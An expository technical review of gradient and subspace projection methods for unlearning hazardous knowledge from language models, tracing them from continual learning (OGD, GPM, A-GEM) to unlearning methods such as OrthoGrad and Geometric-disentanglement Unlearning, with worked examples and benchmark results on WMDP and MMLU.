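# Gradient and Subspace Projection for Removing Hazardous Knowledge from Language Models

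## What unlearning is and what it means to project a gradient

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers have since applied unlearning to copyrighted text in large language models, and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A language model stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, so a change aimed at one topic tends to damage others. Gradient projection can limit that damage by removing, before each forgetting step, the part of the step that would disturb what the model should keep. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, and researchers have used it for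 unlearning since about 2023.

### Weights, loss and gradient

The shared numbers are the model's weights, and models in unlearning experiments usually have several billion of them. Given any stretch of text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0.

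The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that is already trained, using a smaller, chosen set of text. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss.

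A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the loss by roughly $g \cdot \Delta\theta$, the dot product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add up the results). This estimate is called the first-order change. Its error grows with about the square of the step's length, so it is reliable only for short steps. Saying that a loss "does not change to first order" means only that this dot product is zero.

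### The unlearning problem

An unlearning task uses two datasets. The forget set contains examples that represent the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge and skills to keep. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained from the start on the retain set alone. Retraining would achieve this by definition, but it costs far too much for a large model.

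The ideal can be checked in a small artificial case. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200, tries to make it forget ten of them, and compares the result with a second model that never saw those ten. Hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary. To remove knowledge of dangerous biology, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Both were samples, and the forgetting had to generalise from the papers to a whole field.

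### The standard objectives

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the problem as one minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r]$$

Here $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss on retain examples, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the prediction loss, so training makes the forget texts less and less probable. Zhang and colleagues showed that the updates stay at full strength even on examples the model has already forgotten, and that the model soon produces gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds the retain loss to gradient ascent, so training raises the prediction loss on the forget texts while lowering it on the retain texts.

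Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent the collapse. NPO treats each forget text as an answer that a person has rejected. Its gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text instead. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that, without this comparison, nothing in SimNPO's loss keeps the model near its starting point, and reports a steep fall in general ability.

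Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. It pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, while a second loss term keeps those for harmless text close to their original values.

Fan and colleagues compared the first four objectives by using each to make a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget ten of the invented authors. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.62 on a combined measure of its other abilities. Gradient ascent lowered that score to zero, while gradient difference lowered it to 0.56, NPO to 0.57 and SimNPO to 0.58. Gradient difference failed at forgetting, however, because a statistical test could easily distinguish its model from one retrained without the ten authors. The same test could not distinguish the NPO or SimNPO models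 from the retrained one.

### What WMDP and MMLU measure

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down into about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Because a public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, the academics and consultants who wrote WMDP asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts checked each question.

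The score is an imperfect proxy, and Li and colleagues draw conclusions only from low scores. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows. Even a low score can mislead, because a model can fail the questions while the knowledge is still in its weights. Researchers therefore also run relearning tests, in which they train the model further to see what knowledge returns.

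A method that ruined the model completely would appear to succeed on WMDP, so researchers also test the model's other knowledge and skills. They usually use MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). A drop on MMLU is a sign of disruption, meaning damage to knowledge or skills that the model should have kept. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses accuracy on both tests to evaluate its hazardous-knowledge results.

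Questions in both sets have four options, so a model that has forgotten the material entirely should still score about 25% by guessing. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions, which is 84% of the way to chance, and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. SSD, an older method they also tested, left the model at 50.2% on biology and lowered its MMLU score by more than 17 points.

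### Subspaces and orthogonal projection

A gradient with a billion entries is a vector in a billion-dimensional space, and the geometry of ordinary arrows carries over to it. The span of a set of vectors is the subspace of all vectors you can make by scaling them and adding them together. One vector spans a line through the origin, two vectors that point along different lines span a plane, and so on. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. Orthogonal projection splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part orthogonal to it, and keeps one of the two.

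For unlearning, the subspace that matters is the retain subspace, the span of the gradients (or, in some methods, of the layer inputs) that the retain set produces. Subtract from a forgetting step the part that lies in the retain subspace, and what remains is a retain-orthogonal update. With a single retain gradient $g_r$ and a forget gradient $g_f$, the formula is short. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, a study of image-generating models, give it as

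$$\bar{g}_f = g_f - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{g_r \cdot g_r}\, g_r$$

and then take the ascent step $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \bar{g}_f$.

Suppose a model has three weights, with $g_f = (3, 4, 0)$ and $g_r = (1, 0, 0)$. The dot product $g_r \cdot g_f$ is 3 and $g_r \cdot g_r$ is 1, so the formula subtracts $3 \times (1, 0, 0)$ from $g_f$ and leaves $(0, 4, 0)$. The first-order effects of the two possible steps are as follows.

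| Ascent direction | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4, 0)$, unprojected | $25\eta$ | $3\eta$ |
| $(0, 4, 0)$, projected | $16\eta$ | $0$ |

The 25 is $3 \times 3 + 4 \times 4$, and the 16 is $4 \times 4$. Projection leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, but it reduces the forgetting per unit of learning rate by about a third. A learning rate 25/16 times as large would make up the difference in the first-order estimate, although a longer step also makes that estimate less reliable.

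With more than one retain example, we can project against the average of their gradients or, more strictly, against their whole span. Suppose two retain examples have the gradients $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. Their average is $(1, 0, 0)$, so projecting against it again gives $(0, 4, 0)$, and the average retain loss does not change to first order. However, the loss on one example rises by $4\eta$ while the loss on the other falls by the same amount. Projecting against the span would protect both examples, but here it would leave $(0, 0, 0)$, so there would be no first-order forgetting. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its retain subspace as such a span, using the gradients of individual retain examples. For a general subspace, if the columns of a matrix $U$ form an orthonormal basis (directions of length one, all at right angles to one another),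 the retain-orthogonal update is $g_f - UU^{\top} g_f$.

### Why some methods project layer inputs

A full gradient is as large as the model, and storing hundreds of them is costly. The structure of a neural network offers a shortcut. Most of the weights in a language model belong to linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $h = Wx$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the input entry $x_j$ and feeds the output entry $h_i$, so nudging it changes $h_i$ at the rate $x_j$, and the loss at the rate $\delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix,

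$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, x^{\top}$$

The gradient is the outer product of an output-side vector $\delta$ and the layer's input $x$. If $\delta = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 0, 3)$, the gradient's rows are $(2, 0, 6)$ and $(-1, 0, -3)$, both multiples of $x$. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for a squared-error loss, where $\delta$ is the prediction error, and note that other losses change $\delta$ but not the form of the gradient. Over many examples, the gradient is an average of such products (one per token in a language model), so its rows always lie in the span of the layer's inputs.

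A gradient step computed from the input $x$ therefore changes the layer's output on another input $x'$ in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. If the two inputs are orthogonal, the output on $x'$ doesn't change. This means a method can protect a body of text without storing any gradients. It records the layer inputs that the text produces, puts an orthonormal basis for them in the columns of a matrix $V$, and replaces each new gradient $G$ with $G(I - VV^{\top})$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The resulting update maps every input in the protected subspace to zero. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, storing an input direction takes 4,000 numbers, compared with 16 million for a gradient.

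Continual learning has methods of both kinds. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients from earlier tasks and makes new updates orthogonal to them, while the method of Saha and colleagues stores input directions. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) use stored inputs to protect earlier deletions from later ones. They note that orthogonality to an average gradient only requires the effects on different examples to cancel out in total. Requiring the update to vanish on the stored inputs satisfies the condition for every example separately and for any differentiable loss, but it leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move.

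Some methods modify both factors. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, remove common directions from $x$ and from $\delta$ before multiplying them. They use "gradient" only for $\delta$ and call the full product the "update", which can confuse readers who know the other papers.

### Principal components

A few thousand texts produce millions of layer inputs, and between them these would normally span the entire space, leaving an update nowhere to go. Methods therefore keep only the main directions. The standard tool is principal components, the directions along which a set of activations (the vectors inside the network) or gradients varies, ordered from most variance to least. To find them, one stacks the vectors in a matrix, subtracts their mean and applies the singular value decomposition, a factorisation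 that returns orthogonal directions in order of importance. Projecting out the first $K$ components $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from a vector $h$ means subtracting its part along each:

$$h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, computed the components of activations inside the eight-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 on forget-set text. The first few components carried the vast majority of the variance, and the many others each carried little. This is why a few directions can summarize the activations adequately.

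Saha and colleagues use a similar procedure but don't subtract the mean. They keep the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen fraction of the vectors' total squared length. Raising this fraction protects more of the old inputs but leaves fewer directions for the new update. The projection does not protect the parts of the old inputs that lie along the discarded directions.

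## Orthogonal updates in continual learning

Researchers first used gradient projection to reduce catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns one task and then trains on a second, it usually loses much of its skill at the first, even if it is large enough to learn both together. This happens because each gradient depends only on the current batch, which contains no examples from the first task. The forgetting is an unintended side effect of training, as disruption is in unlearning.

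*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes the usual remedies for forgetting as changes to the loss. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, and regularisation adds a penalty for changing the weights or outputs on which old tasks depend. Projection instead changes the direction of each training step. It relies on the network having spare capacity. A network with more weights than training examples has many directions in which a short step leaves its outputs on those examples almost unchanged, and it can learn the new task by moving in those directions.

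### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) worked with image classifiers in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. An image classifier gives each image one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the classifier has finished training on task A and is about to start training on task B.

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) first samples images from task A. For each image, it stores the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to all the weights. Most related methods use the gradient of the loss instead, which is a sum of logit gradients, each multiplied by the prediction error for its class. Once the network has learned task A well, those errors are close to zero, so the loss gradient almost vanishes even though the logit gradients do not. The loss gradient then carries little information about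 which directions matter.

The stored gradients $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are generally not at right angles to one another, so OGD converts them into an orthogonal basis by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its parts along the earlier ones:

$$v_i = u_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{v_j \cdot v_j}\, v_j$$

During task B, the method removes from every loss gradient $g$ its part along each basis vector and steps against what is left:

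$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \tilde g$$

For $u_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $u_2 = (1,0,0)$, Gram–Schmidt keeps $v_1 = (1,1,0)$ and replaces $u_2$ with $v_2 = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0)$. Subtracting the components of a task B gradient $(3,4,5)$ along $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves $(0,0,5)$. Subtracting its components along the original $u_1$ and $u_2$ would instead give $(-3.5, 0.5, 5)$, which is not orthogonal to either $u_1$ or $u_2$.

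A short enough projected step still lowers task B's loss, because $\tilde g \cdot g$ equals the squared length of $\tilde g$, which is positive unless the projection has removed the whole gradient. In that case, as *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) points out, the only update that satisfies the constraint is zero. When task B ends, OGD computes logit gradients for a sample of task B's images and adds them to the basis.

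Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task. Their network had about 90,000 weights, so each task added 18 million numbers to storage. For a language model with seven billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. *FOGO* (2026) calls both the storage and the projection at each step prohibitive for large models.

The experiments used three variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five tasks each. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. In Split MNIST, each task covers two of the ten digits and has its own output layer. The table shows accuracy on the first task after training on all five. EWC is a regularisation method. Joint training had access to all earlier data, so its accuracy is an approximate upper limit.

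| Method | Permuted | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| Joint training | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

OGD prevented much of the forgetting, but substantial forgetting remained outside Split MNIST. One reason is that 200 stored gradients cover a task only partly. In a two-task test on rotated digits, accuracy on the first task was 76.4% with 20 stored gradients, 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. Another reason is that the stored gradients describe the network as it was when the old task ended. They become less accurate as the weights change, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the results worse.

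The problem is clearer over longer task sequences. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) reports that after training on fifteen permuted tasks with OGD, accuracy was 93.4% on the last task but only 38.9% on the first. The variant OGD+ also keeps some old examples and computes fresh gradients for them after each task. Its final accuracy on the first task was 74.7%, which suggests that outdated gradients had caused much of the forgetting.

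### Gradient Projection Memory

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), by Saha and colleagues, stores the main directions of each layer's inputs from old tasks instead of storing gradients. The network learns its first task without constraint. GPM then passes a small sample of training images (300 for permuted MNIST) through the network and builds a basis of input directions for each layer. During the second task, it projects these directions out of every gradient.

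After the second task, GPM collects new layer inputs and subtracts the part that the basis already covers. It applies the singular value decomposition to the remainder and adds the leading directions to the basis until the old and new directions together account for the chosen fraction of the inputs' total squared length. A task whose inputs resemble those of earlier tasks therefore adds few directions.

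A layer with $n$ inputs has at most $n$ independent directions, so the memory has a maximum size that does not depend on the number of tasks. For the small network that Saha and colleagues used on permuted MNIST, the maximum is 0.63 million numbers, and ten tasks filled 69% of it. OGD, at 200 gradients per task, stored about 180 million numbers for the same ten tasks, roughly 400 times the amount filled.

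GPM also tolerates longer steps. Let $\Delta W$ be the total change in a layer's weights since the old task ended. If $\Delta W x = 0$ for an old input $x$, then $(W + \Delta W)x = Wx$ exactly, however large $\Delta W$ is. The first layer's inputs are the images, which don't change, so its outputs on old images stay the same. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The protection is approximate in practice because the basis leaves out minor directions, but it does not rely on a gradient measured at an earlier point in training. Saha and colleagues trained GPM on permuted MNIST with a learning rate ten times the one they used for OGD.

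After ten permuted tasks, GPM averaged 93.9% accuracy across them, compared with 82.6% for OGD and 96.7% for joint training. GPM took 245 seconds to train, while OGD took 1,658. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, GPM's accuracy on old tasks did not measurably fall as the network learned new ones, but its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 79.6% for joint training.

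The stored bases show how quickly the free space can run out. In the second layer of the permuted-MNIST network, the first task used 60 of the 100 input directions and the second used 22. None were left after the sixth, so the layer could not change during the last four tasks. In a different network, five unrelated image datasets used 78% of the available space. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no further learning is possible once the memory is full.

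### A-GEM, the single-gradient version

Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) protects only one direction at a time. It stores examples from old tasks and, at each step, computes their average loss gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ at the current weights. If $g \cdot g_{\text{old}}$ is zero or positive, the step does not raise the old loss to first order, and A-GEM uses $g$ unchanged. If the product is negative, A-GEM subtracts the component of $g$ along $g_{\text{old}}$, using the same single-gradient formula that Mandal and Gottwald later used for unlearning. An older method, GEM, requires a non-negative product for each old task separately and solves a small optimisation problem whenever a step violates this condition.

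A-GEM recomputes $g_{\text{old}}$ at each step, so the gradient does not become outdated. In the MNIST comparison above, it did about as well as OGD. However, it requires old data and protects only the average loss.

If old examples are available, though, training on them directly may work better. Hess and colleagues report that this method, plain replay, consistently beats both GEM and A-GEM in final accuracy. Adding A-GEM's projection to replay made no significant difference on any of four benchmarks. In one set-up, the combined gradient never pointed against the gradient on old examples, so A-GEM never made a projection. Adding GEM's projection to replay raised final accuracy on rotated digits from 91.9% to 93.7%, but cut it from 48.6% to 23.9% on a benchmark of photographs.

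### Why forgetting depends on overlap

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derived a formula that links forgetting to the directions two tasks share. They measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task's test examples. They also assume that the output gradients stay fixed during training, which is approximately true of very wide networks. The network then behaves like a linear model, and for one old task and one new task the result is a bound with three factors:

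$$\text{forgetting} \;\le\; \sigma_1^2 \,\cos^2\theta_1\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of old-task output gradients, and measures how sensitive the old outputs are along their most sensitive direction. The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in the span of the old gradients and a direction in the span of the new ones. The last factor is the squared length of the weight change the new task requires. If the two spans are orthogonal, the cosine is zero and nothing is forgotten. The middle factor is one quarter at 60 degrees and 1 if the spans share a direction.

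Overlap here refers to the tasks' gradients, so two tasks can overlap heavily without looking alike. Farajtabar and colleagues observed that every method they tried, including their own, failed badly when the second task rotated the digits by more than 90 degrees. The bound is compatible with this observation because of its third factor. A network that already does well on the new task needs to change little, so it forgets little even if the tasks overlap completely. Forgetting is worst when the new task uses the same directions as the old one but requires different answers.

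The theory also suggests which directions to store. Doan and colleagues proposed PCA-OGD, which replaces randomly chosen gradients with the first $d$ principal components of a larger sample. The $(d+1)$-th singular value then replaces the first in the bound, so the method should work best when a few directions carry most of the variance. On rotated digits, PCA-OGD with 100 stored directions per task matched OGD with 200. On permuted digits, where the tasks share little structure, it raised average accuracy only from 81.0% to 81.4%. The assumption of fixed gradients was doubtful on these MNIST variants, since the measured gradients kept drifting from task to task.

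### What strict projection costs

The bound covers damage to the old task but not the constraint's effect on the new one. Hess and colleagues list the drawbacks found in earlier work: each new task has a smaller subspace to learn in, old tasks can no longer improve, and the methods perform poorly or fail when the input spaces of different tasks overlap substantially. Unrelated tasks use up the free space quickly, while related tasks use less of it but lose more of each new gradient because more of it lies in the protected subspace.

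*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) describes an ideal procedure that OGD, GPM and related methods approximate. Among all the weight settings that are best for the old tasks, the procedure finds one that is best for the new task. It therefore assumes that the tasks have such a setting in common. When they don't, the learner keeps to the old tasks' solutions, and the paper calls it "obsessed with the past". For example, if task A needs a certain weight to equal 1 and task B needs it to equal 2, the gradient for task B points entirely along the protected direction. Projection reduces that gradient to zero, so the weight stays at 1.

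A small experiment in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) came close to that outcome. After five Split MNIST tasks, OGD still scored 99.9% on the first task but only 42.7% on the fifth, where ordinary training scored 91.0%. Farajtabar and colleagues had reached 99.2% on their fifth task with a separate output layer for each task and more passes over the data, so how much accuracy OGD loses on later tasks depends heavily on the set-up.

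Evidence from language models is more recent. Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, studied low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. An existing method, O-LoRA, uses a penalty to push the adapter for each new task towards orthogonality with the earlier ones. To measure what exact orthogonality would remove, they take the update $\Delta W$ that unconstrained training would make, and a matrix $P$ that projects onto the input directions of the earlier adapters, and compute

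$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W P \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 0 means that projection would remove nothing, and a value of 1 that it would remove the whole update. Without the penalty, between 5.05% and 5.63% of the update lay in the earlier directions, and the penalty cut this to between 0.47% and 0.64%. Dropping the penalty raised their score for how much earlier training helps with the next task from 43.70 to 49.45. The shared part was small, then, but apparently useful. The comparison used one task order and one random seed.

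### Relaxed projection

Since about 2021, much of the work has gone into loosening the constraint. *TRGP* (2022) conjectures that plain projection does the most harm to new tasks that correlate strongly with old ones. For each layer, it selects the most closely related old tasks and lets the new task reuse their frozen weights through a learned scaling matrix. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) modifies the method to give the selected tasks unequal weight. The scaling matrices take up a lot of memory. In the experiments of *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023), TRGP needed about fifty times the parameters of the original network after twenty tasks.

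Singh and colleagues accept, project or discard each update according to its cosine similarity with a sample of stored gradients. In their Split MNIST test, this method reached 86.8% accuracy on the fifth task, compared with 42.7% for OGD. It was less accurate than OGD on the first task (93.6% versus 99.9%) and the third (47.2% versus 54.6%).

Liu and colleagues combine a shared adapter, which accumulates knowledge from all tasks, with a separate adapter for each task. Their full method averaged 80.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.8% for O-LoRA. Most of that gain seems to come from keeping the tasks apart, because the separate adapters alone reached 79.3%, while the shared adapter alone reached 75.6%, no better than O-LoRA. The results are good evidence that strict orthogonality blocks transfer between tasks, but weaker evidence that relaxing it within one shared set of weights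 solves the problem.

Other recent work tries to make projection practical for large models. *Beyond Retention* (2026) computes and projects gradients only for the adapter matrices, which keeps the method feasible for models with billions of weights. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) addresses the lack of access to pre-training data. Someone who fine-tunes a language model wants to preserve its general knowledge as well as the earlier fine-tuning tasks, but usually doesn't have the pre-training data, so the method has to estimate the gradients it should protect.

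### From new tasks to forgetting

Farajtabar and colleagues remarked that their projection could be useful wherever a training step should interfere as little as possible with examples the network has already learned. Unlearning is such a case, with the retain set replacing the old task and the forgetting objective replacing the new one. The projection formulas stay the same, although the step may now raise a loss instead of lowering it.

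Unlearning avoids some of the difficulties of continual learning. OGD has to use outdated gradients because the old data are no longer available. In unlearning, the retain set remains available, so a method can recompute the protected directions as the weights change. A single unlearning run also protects only one body of knowledge, and the free space does not shrink with each task unless deletion requests keep arriving. However, the retain set is still only a sample of everything the model should keep, a problem similar to fine-tuning a model whose pre-training data are unknown.

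Overlap is harder to handle in unlearning than in continual learning. A language model learns hazardous and harmless knowledge together during pre-training, and ordinary training does not keep them in separate directions. In continual learning, a method that relaxes the orthogonality constraint can benefit from overlap, because weights that served an old task may help with a new one. Unlearning gains no such benefit from the directions it shares with retained knowledge. Relaxing the constraint allows more forgetting but causes more disruption, while enforcing it can leave some of the unwanted knowledge in place.

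## Forgetting steps kept orthogonal to retained knowledge

A retain-orthogonal update is a forgetting step minus the part that lies in the retain subspace. If such updates work as intended, the model loses the hazardous knowledge and everything else stays as it was. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

- The retain sample stands for everything worth keeping.
- A step orthogonal to the sample's gradients leaves the knowledge behind them intact.
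- Enough of the forgetting step survives the projection for the model to forget.

Orthogonality keeps the retain loss unchanged only to first order, so the protection is approximate in real training. The fraction of the forgetting step left after projection depends on how much the forget and retain data overlap. An experimenter can measure this fraction and the change in retain loss during a run. Checking whether the retain sample is representative is harder, because the method has no data on what the sample omits.

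### From image classifiers to language models

Unlearning researchers first projected against a single average gradient. According to Mandal and Gottwald, Bae and co-authors introduced this method, gradient surgery, in 2023. Mandal and Gottwald's own method, UNO, instead adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the forget and retain gradients towards a right angle.

*Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) applies projected-gradient unlearning to image classifiers. The method computes matrices that summarise the directions the retained training data use, and keeps forgetting steps orthogonal to those directions. Null-space calibration (Huiqiang Chen and co-authors, 2024) keeps the forgetting gradient orthogonal to the retained data's layer features, much as GPM does for old tasks.

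Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why neither method transfers directly to language models. Both methods assume a small, fixed set of classes, whereas a language model generates open-ended text. Both also factorise large matrices: a layer with 4,000 to 8,000 inputs needs a matrix with that many rows and columns, and a language model has many layers. This computation is not always an obstacle, however. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate such subspaces from a sample of harmless text and let low-rank adapters act only on the remaining input directions.

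### OrthoGrad

People who want to remove something from a published model often don't have its training data. For example, the speech recogniser Whisper large-V3 learned from more than five million hours of private recordings, so outsiders must use a small public collection as the retain set. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, designed OrthoGrad for this situation. They argue that averaging the retain gradients wastes information when examples are few, and that a method should protect each example separately.

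Their derivation starts from an ideal case in which unlearning leaves the loss $\ell_i$ on each of $N$ retain examples at its original value. Each example imposes one condition on the model's $d$ weights, so the weight settings that meet all $N$ conditions form a smooth surface of dimension $d - N$, provided the losses are continuously differentiable and their gradients are linearly independent. A direction $v$ is tangent to this surface when $\nabla \ell_i \cdot v = 0$ for every retain example $i$. The steepest way to raise the forget loss without leaving the surface is therefore to follow the forget gradient after projecting out all $N$ retain gradients.

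Following the surface exactly would require every retain gradient at every step, plus a correction for the surface's curvature. OrthoGrad approximates it with small batches. At each step it computes the average gradient $g_f$ on a batch of forget examples and a separate gradient for each of $k$ retain examples. A QR decomposition, which does the same job as Gram–Schmidt, turns the retain gradients into orthonormal directions $q_1, \dots, q_k$. The update is

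$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g_f \cdot q_i)\, q_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\alpha\, \bar g_r - (1-\alpha)\, g_f^{\perp}\right]$$

where $\bar g_r$ is the average retain gradient and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights climb the forget loss along the projected gradient and descend the retain loss at the same time, so OrthoGrad includes ordinary training on the retain set. In the image experiments $\alpha$ was 0.8 or 0.9.

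OrthoGrad also trains only low-rank adapters. In a vision transformer, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 86 million to 884,000 and the computation per step by about 40%.

Shamsian and colleagues measured what each component contributes by making a small version of Whisper forget one speaker. The retain set was a tenth of the other speakers' training recordings. The table gives word error rates, averaged over five choices of speaker. The error should be high for the forgotten speaker and low for everyone else. Before unlearning, the error rate was 10.1% on new recordings of the speaker to be forgotten and 11.1% on the test set.

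| Variant | Forgotten speaker, new recordings | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average retain gradient | 64.3% | 29.4% |
| Per-sample gradients | 96.4% | 26.9% |
| Average gradient, adapters | 63.3% | 41.2% |
| Per-sample gradients, adapters | 81.2% | 16.4% |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5% | 14.0% |

Without adapters, per-sample projection barely improved the mean test error, but it cut the standard deviation across speakers from 14.1 points to 0.6. It also made the forgetting carry over to new recordings. The large drop in test error came only when Shamsian and colleagues combined per-sample projection with adapters. Adding adapters to the average-gradient version made its test error worse.

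On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, OrthoGrad had the best combined score for forgetting 5,000 random training images, but SSD scored better for forgetting a whole class. SSD did badly on WMDP in Li and colleagues' experiments, so rankings on image classifiers do not reliably predict how well a method removes hazardous knowledge from language models. Shamsian and colleagues did not test OrthoGrad on a language model.

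### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), from Zhou and colleagues, can be added to existing language-model objectives such as NPO and SimNPO. It modifies the gradient just before the optimiser uses it and leaves the objective unchanged.

Let $T_r$ be the span of the loss gradients of all individual retain examples. The method is based on the fact that a small step $\Delta\theta$ leaves the total loss of every finite group of retain examples unchanged to first order if and only if $\Delta\theta$ is orthogonal to $T_r$. The gradient of a group's total loss is a sum of vectors in $T_r$, so a step orthogonal to $T_r$ cannot change that loss to first order. Conversely, a group may consist of a single example, so a step that leaves every group's loss unchanged to first order must be orthogonal to each example's gradient, and hence to $T_r$.

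Many steps satisfy this condition. Zhou and colleagues show that, among those of a given length, the projected forget gradient reduces the forgetting objective fastest. Their full update adds a repair part:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho\left(P_{\perp} \nabla L_f + P_{T} \nabla L_r\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the step size, $P_T$ projects onto $T_r$, and $P_\perp$ projects onto the directions orthogonal to $T_r$. $L_f$ is a loss that falls as the model forgets, such as the negative of the prediction loss on the forget texts. The repair part, $P_T \nabla L_r$, lowers the retain loss, and the forgetting part, $P_\perp \nabla L_f$, has no first-order effect on it.

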